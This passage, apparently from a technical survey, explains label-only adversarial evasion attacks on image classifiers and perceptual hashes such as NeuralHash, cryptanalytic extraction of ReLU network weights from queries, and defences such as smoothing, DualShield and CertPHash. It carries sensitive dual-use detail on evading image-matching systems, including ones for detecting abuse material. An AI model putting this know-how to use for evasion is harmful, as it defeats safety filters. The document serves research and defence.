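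The boundary's curvature also matters around a single boundary point. A random step with an RMS size of one brightness level has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.5, but typically moves the picture only about 0.004 at right angles to a flat boundary. Almost all of the movement is along the boundary, so even a slight bend could change the resulting label. But the step moves along the boundary in thousands of directions at once, and bends towards the picture can cancel bends away from it. The method therefore needs only a low mean curvature, which is the curvature averaged over all directions along the boundary. Rahmati and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the boundaries of deep networks have low mean curvature near real pictures.

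They tested GeoDA on 350 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ size of the change:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, broad patterns only | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

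The last figure is an RMS change of about 0.7 brightness levels, which is too small to see. An appendix lists the same three medians for GeoDA as the table but with different query counts (500, 2,000 and 10,000), so at least one set of counts must be wrong. Rahmati and colleagues also give a median of 0.026 for DeepFool, an attack that uses gradients. If this were on the same scale as the other results, the RMS change would be only 0.02 levels, so they may have measured it on a different scale.

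The estimated normal vector also helps an attacker who wants to change as few pixel values as possible, a problem similar to the one Lowd and Meek posed. The attacker sets the values with the largest components in the estimate to black or white. With 10,000 queries, this fooled ResNet-50 on 91% of pictures, and the median change affected 2.4% of the values. An attack with gradients succeeded on every picture and changed 0.23% of the values.

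### What do the attacks assume about the boundary?

Other label-only attacks also start from a wrongly labelled picture and work back towards the original, but they rely on different properties of the boundary:

| Attack | How it searches | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Takes random sideways steps and steps towards the original, keeping those that leave the label wrong | Room to move while the label stays wrong |
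| HopSkipJump | Estimates the normal vector, steps along it, then bisects towards the original | A nearly flat boundary over the short distance it samples |
| GeoDA | Estimates the normal vector, then starts again from the original in that direction | A nearly flat boundary from the current point to the nearest one |
| SurFree | Tries new directions without estimating the normal vector | Boundary geometry simple enough to guide the trials |
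| CGBA | Estimates the normal vector, then bisects along a semicircle | Different labels at the two ends of the semicircle |

The Boundary Attack relies on the weakest assumptions, but it wastes the most queries because it uses almost no information from past steps. GeoDA relies on the strongest assumption and benefits most when that assumption is true.

CGBA replaces the straight blend between the original and the current boundary point with a semicircle. The blend is the semicircle's diameter, and the arc bulges towards the side the estimated normal vector points to. If the line from the original to a point on the arc makes an angle $\psi$ with the diameter, that point's distance from the original is the diameter times $\cos\psi$, so no point on the arc is farther away than the current boundary point. The arc starts at a correctly labelled picture and ends at a wrongly labelled one, so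 it must cross the boundary however much the boundary bends.

A semicircular arc is also ideal when the boundary is flat. By Thales's theorem, lines from any point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle. So if the boundary is a straight line in the plane of the arc, the point where it cuts the arc is the closest boundary point to the original in that plane. When the estimated normal vector is at 60° to the current direction, a single search along the arc can halve the change.

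Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that flat approximations of the decision boundary fail on modern networks because the boundary has narrow regions with sharp bends. They run CGBA's search on the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code and rebuilds the picture from it. To avoid blurring the original picture, they add the difference between two rebuilt pictures to it. This mostly limits the attack to changes that an autoencoder trained on photographs can produce.

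Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1,000 queries and any wrong label allowed, the new attack's altered pictures had a mean SSIM of 0.977, compared with 0.682 for CGBA and 0.546 for HopSkipJump. The ranking of the older attacks depends on the network. With 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump scored higher than CGBA on ResNet-50 (0.936 against 0.892) and lower on a vision transformer (0.940 against 0.993). When the attacker needed a particular wrong label on ResNet-50, CGBA's SSIM fell from 0.373 to 0.326 as the budget grew from 1,000 to 10,000 queries. Khine and colleagues explain that the region with the desired label is often narrow and its boundary highly curved, and a variant called CGBA-H works better in such regions. SSIM is higher for smooth changes, so part of the new attack's lead may come from making smoother changes rather than smaller ones.

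### How small are the changes now?

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues compared their new attack, ARS-OPT, with 13 others. ARS-OPT tries to find the direction in which the boundary is closest. It turns slightly, moves the current distance from the original image and checks the label. If the label is already wrong, the boundary is no farther away in the new direction, so ARS-OPT doesn't need to measure the distance in every direction it tests. It combines many of these results to estimate the best turn. It also uses momentum, carrying over part of its earlier turns and making each estimate slightly ahead along them.

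Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version, the excess distance after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/T^2$. Their corresponding bound for Sign-OPT, an older attack without momentum, is proportional to $(\ln T)/T$. The proof assumes that distance is a smooth, convex function of direction, which may not hold for a real network.

The next table gives the mean $\ell_2$ size of the change over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Any wrong label counts as success. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and Swin is a transformer that takes pictures of 224 by 224.

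| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT in 9,408 dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
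| ARS-OPT with two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

After 2,000 queries, GeoDA finds smaller changes than HopSkipJump on both networks. After 10,000, most of that advantage is gone on Inception-v4, and on Swin GeoDA's changes are nearly twice as large as HopSkipJump's. This would be expected if treating the boundary as flat helps at first but works poorly for finding its nearest point. These figures are larger than those in Rahmati and colleagues' table partly because they are means rather than medians, and a few pictures that need large changes can raise a mean without affecting a median.

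Prior knowledge reduced the change more than momentum did. After 10,000 queries on Swin, the mean change was 9.90 with Sign-OPT and 7.21 with ARS-OPT. Searching fewer dimensions lowered it to 3.99, and adding surrogates to the search over all dimensions lowered it to 3.23, an RMS change of about two brightness levels.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label starts the search from a picture that already has that label, so the first step is a blend of two photographs. After 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT, searching in 9,408 dimensions, had reduced the mean change to 3.79 on Swin and 7.38 on Inception-v4. *GuidedRay* (September 2026), a targeted attack, also needs pictures of the target class, but no surrogate model.

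CLIP was harder to fool. Xu and colleagues counted an attack on it as successful if the RMS change was below about eight brightness levels. Without a surrogate, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of pictures within 10,000 queries, and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. Using two surrogates raised ARS-OPT's success rate to 78.8% within the same number of queries.

Liu and colleagues' attack, from January 2026, needs far fewer queries but allows a larger change. It can alter every pixel value by up to 0.05 of the full range, or about 13 brightness levels. Like the fast gradient sign method, it moves every value up or down by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find the sign of each change. The attack starts from noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture, then flips the signs for whole groups of pixels and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer.

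Much of the attack's success comes from its starting noise. The noise reached ResNet-50's boundary with a mean $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.078, compared with 0.36 for a blend, so many pictures were close to the limit of 0.05 before the search began. The attacker also doesn't need to get all the signs right. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for the 20% to 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients fooled networks more than 70% of the time.

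They tested 200 pictures in each setting. The table compares their attack with HopSkipJump and with ADBA, an earlier attack that also searches for signs. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of objects in unusual contexts.

| Network and pictures | Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
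| A large CLIP model, ObjectNet | 100 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| A large CLIP model, ObjectNet | 1,000 | 25.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 10.5% | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

HopSkipJump's low scores may be partly due to the distance measure. The other two attacks can only make changes that spread evenly over the picture, while HopSkipJump has to find such changes.

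Adversarial training helped a great deal. Label-only attackers failed against adversarially trained networks on about half of the ImageNet pictures and four fifths of the CIFAR-10 ones. The newest attack beat ADBA by only 3.5 percentage points, which could be chance, because a success rate near 50% on 200 pictures has a margin of error of about seven points. These networks also differ in design from the ordinary ones, so training may not explain all of their added resistance.

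Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same limit on the change. They succeeded on 75% to 100% of pictures, using about 20 queries on average. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that label-only attacks often need far more, up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, which a service can look for.

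### When precision wastes queries

Bisection takes few queries on one line, but an attacker who repeats it for every direction needs many. With 1,000 queries to estimate which way to turn, an attacker who spends ten on each distance measurement can cover only 100 random directions. Even perfect measurements determine the best turn only within those 100 dimensions, so the estimate's cosine with the best turn is about $\sqrt{100/150{,}528}$, or 0.026. Asking only whether the boundary is nearer or farther gives less information per direction but takes one query, so the attacker can cover 1,000 directions and reach a cosine of 0.065, which is 2.5 times as high.

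Experiments support this. An attack called RayS bisects whenever it needs the distance in a new candidate direction. ADBA compares two candidates at the same distance, gradually reduces that distance, and usually stops as soon as one of them no longer fools the network. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, ADBA succeeded on 49.5% of pictures within 100 queries and RayS on 25.0%. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 93.5% and 89.5%. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, their success rates were nearly equal, but successful attacks took a median of 58 queries with ADBA and 91 with RayS. The two attacks also choose their candidates differently, so bisection may not explain the whole difference.

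Using more queries to locate the boundary precisely is worthwhile at the point where the attacker estimates a normal vector. Bisection leaves that point slightly on the wrongly labelled side of the boundary. Rahmati and colleagues found that if the random steps are too small to cross back over the boundary, every query returns a wrong label and the average gives no information about the normal vector. Steps that are too large also make every label wrong, because the noise spoils the picture. They therefore choose a step size at which about half of the labels are wrong.

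## Can a network's parameters be read from where its output bends?

A label-only attacker learns just enough about a network to change its answer for one picture. With many more queries, an attacker can sometimes recover the network's weights, because each bend in a ReLU network's output marks a point where a unit switches on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses these bends to recover the weights, the reverse of ExactLine, which computes the bends from known weights.

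### Two units, two bends

Suppose a network has two inputs and two ReLU units, and its output is

$$f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 - 1).$$

The attacker knows none of these numbers but can submit any input and read $f$ exactly. Suppose they fix $x_2$ at 0.2 and raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1. The slope is 0 at the start and 5 at the end, so the output must bend somewhere. If there were only one bend, it would be where the two end pieces meet when extended, at $x_1 = 0.48$, and the output there would be 0. The actual output is 0.24, so there is more than one bend. The attacker splits the line at 0.5, where the slope is 3, and repeats the calculation for each half. This time the predicted outputs match the actual ones, and the bends are at 0.4 and 0.6.

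This shortcut takes fewer queries than bisecting down to each bend, but it can fail. If the output were the first unit minus the second, the extended end pieces would meet at 0.3, and the output there would match the prediction even though it doesn't bend at that point. Carlini and colleagues say such cases are rare in practice.

Next, the attacker takes small steps in both inputs to measure the gradient on either side of each bend:

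| Bend | Gradient before | Gradient after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0.4$ | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| $x_1 = 0.6$ | (3, −1) | (5, 3) | (2, 4) |

A unit that doesn't switch contributes the same amount on both sides, so it cancels out, leaving the switching unit's weights multiplied by whatever factor the rest of the network applies to its output. One unit therefore has weights in the ratio 3 to −1, and the other in the ratio 1 to 2. A unit's input is zero at its bend, which determines the constants. For the second bend, $0.6 + 2 \times 0.2 + b = 0$ gives $b = -1$.

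The attacker can't tell whether a unit has weights (1, 2) and a factor of 2, or weights (2, 4) and a factor of 1, but doesn't need to, because both give the same output for every input. The sign of the weights matters, but the change in gradient doesn't reveal it. A unit with weights (1, 2) that switches on changes the gradient by exactly as much as a unit with weights (−1, −2) that switches off.

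In this example, the gradient at the start of the line shows that both units were off there. It was (0, 0), but it would have been (−3, 1) or (−2, −4) with one unit on, or (−5, −3) with both on. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ combinations to check. The attacker can instead solve a system of equations, but only if the layer has enough independent inputs to determine the answer.

### Deeper layers

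In a network with several layers, the attacker doesn't know which layer caused a given bend. Carlini and colleagues find out by checking whether measurements at different bends match. Two bends from the same first-layer unit give the same weights, up to scale, wherever they are. Two bends from the same deeper unit usually give unrelated results, because different first-layer units are active at the two points.

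Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and start on the second layer. But they can't vary each of the second layer's inputs separately. At any given point, about half of the first layer's units output zero, so the second-layer weights attached to them have no effect, and each bend gives only some of a unit's weights. The attacker has to find several bends from the same unit and combine the partial results, which must agree where they overlap, apart from a common factor.

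Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 experiments, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues reduced the errors by using their initial estimates of the weights to predict where a unit should bend, searching nearby for the true bends, and solving for the weights again. This typically reduced a layer's relative error from about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-11}$ or less.

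| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Queries | Limit on the copy's output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The largest of these networks recognised MNIST digits, and extracting it took less than an hour. Deeper networks had to be very narrow because, in general, Carlini and colleagues could find the signs only by trying every combination, and a layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ combinations.

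Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to avoid this search. At one of a unit's bends, they nudged the input in the direction that changes the unit most, then in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change on to the output when it is active and blocks it when inactive, so the output usually moves more on the active side. This comparison can be wrong at a single bend, so they repeated it at 200 bends for each unit.

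They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.25 million parameters. When they used the method on every layer, it got 10 of 2,048 signs wrong, all among the low-confidence results that the procedure checks again. Combined with faster methods for some layers, it would take about 30 minutes on 256 processor cores. They recovered only the signs and treated the rest of each weight as known.

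That was a large assumption. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, report that earlier methods could rarely recover any weights beyond the third hidden layer. They found two main reasons. The equations for deeper weights often contained too few independent measurements, and bends from still deeper layers could pass for bends of the layer under attack. After addressing both, they extracted two networks from their outputs alone, each with eight hidden layers of just eight units:

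| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 300 million | 930 million |
| Time on a desktop processor | 1.8 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Weights recovered, of those that can affect the output | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Inputs for which no missing weight matters | 75% | 73% |
| Relative error on about three quarters of inputs | up to 0.003% | up to 0.036% |

The share of weights recovered looks almost perfect because the first layer, which is the easiest to extract, has most of the weights (98% in the CIFAR-10 network). The share of inputs is more informative, but those inputs are random points with values between −1,000 and 1,000, so it doesn't show how well the copies handle real pictures. Depth also increased the number of queries needed per weight, from about 30 for the largest network in the 2020 experiments to about 40,000 for these. With 16 units per layer, the attack got no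 further than the seventh hidden layer, and Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as the main remaining obstacle.

### Bends in the decision boundary

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is also made of flat pieces, and it usually bends where it crosses a point at which a unit switches, so labels alone can reveal some of these points. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues had expected that returning only the label would easily defeat their attack. Labels don't show slopes, and a bend in the middle of the "dog" region leaves the label unchanged.

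*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first label-only extraction, which used the decision boundary, but finding the signs took exponential time, and the test networks had at most four hidden units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that runs in polynomial time. The attacker follows a flat piece of the boundary until it bends, then measures the normal vectors on both sides.

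At a first-layer bend, the gradient of the gap between the scores changes by a multiple of the unit's weight vector $w$, as in the small example. Labels give the direction of each gradient but not its length, so the attacker learns only that $w$ lies in the plane containing the boundary's normal vectors on either side of the bend. Another bend of the same unit gives a different plane, and the two planes meet along $w$. To find the sign of $w$, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from the bend and compares how soon deeper units switch. They tend to switch sooner on the side where the first-layer unit is active, because their inputs change faster there.

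The test network had 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. Most weights were accurate to at least 18 bits, or about one part in 260,000. These tests ran the steps separately rather than as a complete attack. They assumed perfect copies of the earlier layers and computed normal vectors from the network's own parameters. The times also exclude grouping the bends by unit, which would have taken weeks without further optimisation.

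Later papers found problems with extracting parameters from deep networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that units which are almost always active can make the difficulty of extraction grow exponentially with depth. *Normal Alignment* (2026) found that the existing test for signs was only slightly better than guessing and could give wrong answers with high confidence in deeper layers. The paper's replacement test recovered every sign in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 units, where the earlier test would have left $2^{52}$ combinations to try.

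*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and classified digits or pictures of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random noise. For larger networks, attackers still need some information from inside the network. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) recovered weights up to sign from labels alone for several convolutional networks, but used the true gradients for a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture.

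### How exact must the arithmetic be?

These attacks assume high-precision arithmetic, usually 64-bit. The piece counts from ExactLine suggest why. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined had an average of 14,065 pieces on the line from black to a picture. If a score rises by 10 along that line, it rises by about 0.0007 on an average piece. The next table compares this rise with the smallest difference that each format can record for a score between 8 and 16:

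| Format of the score | Smallest difference | Differences that fit into the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0078 | 0.09 |
| Three decimal places | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000095 | 750 |
| 64-bit | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹¹ |

In the first two formats, a typical piece is too short to show any slope. A 32-bit score gives the slope to about one part in several hundred, which is probably too coarse for a deep network if errors grow a hundredfold from one layer to the next. Rounding inside the network adds further error.

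Coarse outputs alone don't rule out extraction. Even when the network returns only a label, an attacker can locate the point where the label changes as precisely as the inputs and the network's arithmetic allow. A score rounded to three decimal places provides similar points wherever its last digit changes. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened an attack that solves equations for the parameters of simpler models, but the attack still did far better than training a copy on labels.

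Ordinary image files, however, allow little precision. Each value has only 256 possible levels, so an attacker who must submit such files can't take tiny steps or try values far outside the normal range.

### Other activation functions and larger networks

Carlini and colleagues described piecewise linearity as the only assumption fundamental to their 2020 attack. A smooth function such as GELU has no sharp bends to find, but networks that use one may still be vulnerable to other methods. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites an extraction attack on networks with "non-linear activations" that Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026.

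Piecewise linear alternatives to ReLU offer no such protection. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned factor instead of replacing them with zero. Leaky ReLU does the same with a fixed factor. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest Leaky ReLU network, and none in the ReLU version. This is probably because a Leaky ReLU unit still has a nonzero output when its input is negative, so the weights attached to it continue to affect the network's output. Their attack wasn't black-box, since it had access to gradients and hidden values.

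The networks in all these experiments are also much simpler than the image models companies deploy. The 1.25-million-parameter network classified only 52% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the best vision transformer that Canales-Martínez and colleagues mention reaches 99.5%. They argue that their method applies unchanged to convolutional networks, because a convolution is a special kind of fully connected layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), however, describes such attacks as inapplicable to its larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

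### Exact pieces and approximate straightness

Few of these obstacles would stop an evasion attack. Blending works on NeuralHash even though the output is only 96 bits and the network may not be exactly piecewise linear. If the similarity curve is a few per cent off a straight line, the attacker can adjust the blend slightly. GeoDA also works when the boundary is only roughly flat, because the attacker can correct the direction in the next round.

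Extraction requires bends in the network's output that are sharp enough and far enough apart for the attacker to assign each one to a single unit. Weakness to blending and weakness to extraction can therefore occur separately. A network with smooth activations might be nearly linear between two photographs and have no sharp bends to measure. A small ReLU network might bend so strongly that a straight line describes it badly, which would make its bends easier to find.

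### What is a copy worth?

A copy of the network helps with evasion mainly because the attacker can compute gradients on it. They can compute a normal vector directly instead of estimating it from thousands of labels, and run attacks of many steps offline, so the service receives only the finished picture. Carlini and colleagues add that access to a model's parameters can help attackers reconstruct private training data, such as recognisable faces. NeuralHash's parameters were on users' devices, so nobody had to extract them through queries.

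Extracting a network takes many queries if the attacker only wants its gradients for evasion. At 10,000 queries per picture, the 3 million queries for the largest network in the 2020 experiments would be enough for label-only attacks on 300 pictures, and the 930 million for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network would be enough for 93,000.

A rough copy of a network may work as well as an exact one for fooling it. Biswas and colleagues point out that two networks can make the same predictions with different parameters. That difference matters to an attacker who wants to steal the exact network, but fooling it requires only gradients that point roughly the right way, which surrogate networks already provide.

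## Which defences help, and against which attacks?

Evading a classifier or matcher requires a boundary close to the picture, answers that reveal the attacker's progress towards it, and enough queries to use those answers. Finding a near-collision or learning about a picture from its code requires similar pictures to have similar codes. Most defences remove only one of these conditions. Bhatia and Meng's remedy makes codes useless for judging similarity but does not move the boundaries.

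### Scrambling the finished code

Bhatia and Meng propose running NeuralHash's 96 bits through SHA-256 and comparing the results. Identical codes still match, but codes that differ by even one bit become unrelated. When they repeated the blending experiment with this step added, similarity to both originals stayed near 0.5 except close to the two ends of the blend. Neighbouring blends had a similarity of either 1 or about 0.5, as Bhatia and Meng had expected of an ideal hash. In their control tests, this step also reduced class-guessing to chance and made near-collisions much harder to find.

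They concede in a footnote that evasion "will clearly work just as well", since any blend that changes the NeuralHash code also changes its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 also cannot separate pictures whose NeuralHash codes are equal, so the collisions that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found between different faces would remain.

The main drawback of scrambling codes with SHA-256 is that it rules out threshold matching. A service can only check whether two scrambled codes are equal, so a picture escapes if an attacker or ordinary JPEG compression flips a single bit of its code. The service could restore some tolerance by listing the scrambled form of every code close to each code on its list. That is manageable for a tolerance of three bits, but ten bits would take about 13 trillion entries per picture. Anyone who obtained a scrambled code could also scramble the codes close to one they already knew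 and look for a match, so SHA-256 doesn't fully hide that two codes are very similar.

Scrambling also does little if the hash runs on the user's device, where the user could read the 96 bits before SHA-256 scrambles them. It helps most when a service computes the hashes on its own servers and someone might steal the list.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing tackles evasion by guaranteeing a minimum distance to the boundary. The service makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier or matcher on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would give that answer, the certified radius is

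$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

No change with an $\ell_2$ length below $R$ can alter the majority answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

The formula gives the distance from the picture to a flat boundary. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 90% of noisy copies match. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy across, and its standard deviation is 0.1 however many pixels the picture has. If 90% of copies stay on the matching side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, or 0.128. Most noisy copies therefore still match if an attacker moves the picture by less than that. The proof shows that a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change is the worst case, so if 90% of copies match with a boundary of any other shape, most will also still match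 after any change smaller than 0.128.

The service can't test every possible noisy copy, so it estimates a lower limit for $p$ from a sample. If 5,000 copies all match, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.9986, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about 7 billion copies, all matching. Stronger noise would reach that radius with fewer copies, but it also hides the detail that distinguishes one picture from another.

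### What DualShield guarantees

*Double Down on Defense*, by Bangjie Sun and three co-authors (August 2026), applies smoothing to existing hashes. Its defence, DualShield, adds noise to both the uploaded picture and the reference picture, and declares a match if most of the noisy pairs match. It also hardens each reference picture before publication by altering every pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. This keeps the picture's code within matching distance of the codes of its copies, even when the copies contain noise or an attacker's changes.

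Sun's team tested eight hashes on three image datasets. DualShield reduced the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8% and of black-box attacks from 20.6% to 1.3%. Smoothing alone reduced the rates to 43.8% and 18.0%. The mean certified radius was about 0.3 for every hash.

The radius and the attack sizes are both $\ell_2$ distances over all 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour picture, with each value between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.3 is an RMS change of less than a tenth of a brightness level. An attacker who can submit only ordinary image files could change about 5,800 values, less than 1% of the total, by one level each before leaving the guaranteed region. The smallest attack tested had a limit of 40, more than 130 times the radius. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing against attacks of the size tested, and the low success rates apply only to the particular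 attacks that Sun's team tried.

The radius doesn't show which hash is strongest either, because seven of the eight had a mean radius of 0.2993, the highest that can be certified with 5,000 noisy copies.

The results for NeuralHash show how much each part of the defence contributes:

| ℓ2 limit | RMS change, in levels | White-box success: undefended | Smoothing only | DualShield | Black-box success: undefended | Smoothing only | DualShield |
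|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 100% | 43.7% | 0% | 16.3% | 13.7% | 0% |
| 90 | 26 | 100% | 76.0% | 1.7% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 180 | 52 | 100% | 94.3% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 57.0% | 13.3% |

Most of the protection comes from hardening, which works only if the platform can alter a picture before anyone else has a copy. Hardening may therefore suit an artist's new work, but not known abuse material or photographs already in circulation. For those, the figures for smoothing alone apply.

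### What DualShield costs

Pictures hardened for NeuralHash had a mean SSIM of only 0.71 to 0.76 with their originals, depending on the collection, although Sun's team describe the hardening as imperceptible. Two other hashes needed much smaller changes, with mean SSIMs of 0.92 and 0.99.

Certifying one match takes 5,100 noisy comparisons, 100 to choose the answer and 5,000 to estimate $p$. A service could use fewer if it skipped the certificate, but it would still need either the reference pictures or the codes of many noisy copies of each. An ordinary matcher needs only one code per picture.

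DualShield also made some hashes worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits. The share of lightly cropped copies that NeuralHash missed rose from 0% to 26.7%. For SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, it rose from 2.0% to 79.3%. The certificate doesn't cover cropping or rotation, so an attacker who can't get past DualShield with faint pixel changes could crop the picture instead.

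The test for false matches was too small to show how DualShield would perform with a long list. None of 2,000 pairs of unrelated images matched under NeuralHash with the defence in place, but the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a harmless picture would match about 150 entries on a list of 100,000.

### Why black-box attacks often failed without a defence

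Black-box attacks on undefended hashes had an average success rate of 20.6% in the DualShield tests, while Bhatia and Meng's blends changed the NeuralHash code for every pair. The results differ mainly because the two studies defined success differently. Bhatia and Meng counted any changed bit as a success, but the matcher in the DualShield tests allowed 20% of the bits to differ, so an attacker had to flip at least 20 of NeuralHash's 96 bits.

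In the toy model, flipping 20 bits takes a blend with about 43% of the second picture. If the two photographs differ by 80 levels (RMS), this blend changes the first picture by about 120 in $\ell_2$ distance, which only the largest of the three limits allows. At the smallest limit, a blend could include about 14% of the second picture and would flip about five bits. Sun's team didn't test blending. Their black-box attack, which could make at most 1,500 queries per picture, did better than this estimate at the smaller limits.

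The average also includes two hashes trained to resist attack, against which the black-box attack never succeeded. Without them, the average success rate is 27.5%, and the rate for NeuralHash alone is 35.2%. White-box attacks succeeded against undefended NeuralHash every time under the same matching rule, so the black-box rate is low because a good direction is hard to find with few queries.

### Training a hash with guarantees

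The two resistant hashes come from CertPHash, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2025. Yang and colleagues train a network to reproduce an existing hash's codes while limiting how much a small change to the picture can alter those codes. They calculate the limit by following a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. In the two-pixel camera, where $S = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, changing each pixel by up to 0.05 can change $S$ by at most $0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35$. The night picture has $S = -3$, so its score cannot rise above −2.65 and it keeps its label.

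In a deep network, such ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, because the simplest way to calculate them ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, treating the two terms of $x - x$ separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. CertPHash includes these ranges in its training, so the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

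The next table gives results on photographs of 64 by 64 pixels for networks trained to reproduce PhotoDNA codes. The guarantee covers every change of up to eight levels per pixel value. The gradient-based attack in the last column made slightly larger changes, with a maximum that averaged about nine levels.

| Training | Pictures with a guarantee | Pictures that evaded the matcher |
|---|---|---|
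| Ordinary | 0% | 89% |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 69% |
| CertPHash | 100% | 1% |

A missing guarantee doesn't mean that an attack exists. Almost none of the adversarially trained network's pictures had a guarantee, yet the attack failed on 31% of them. Yang and colleagues also certified resistance to collisions for about 95% of pictures, but only with a small network and handwritten digits, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks.

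CertPHash took about five times as long to train as the ordinary network (5.9 hours against 1.2), but it needs no extra computation to produce a hash. Yang and colleagues report that it also recognises pictures well after ordinary edits. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that an edited copy's hash is closer to the original's than an unrelated picture's is. CertPHash averaged 0.98 over 16 kinds of edit, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. However, its training included many of the same kinds of edit, and the pictures were much smaller than the 360 by 360 pixels NeuralHash takes.

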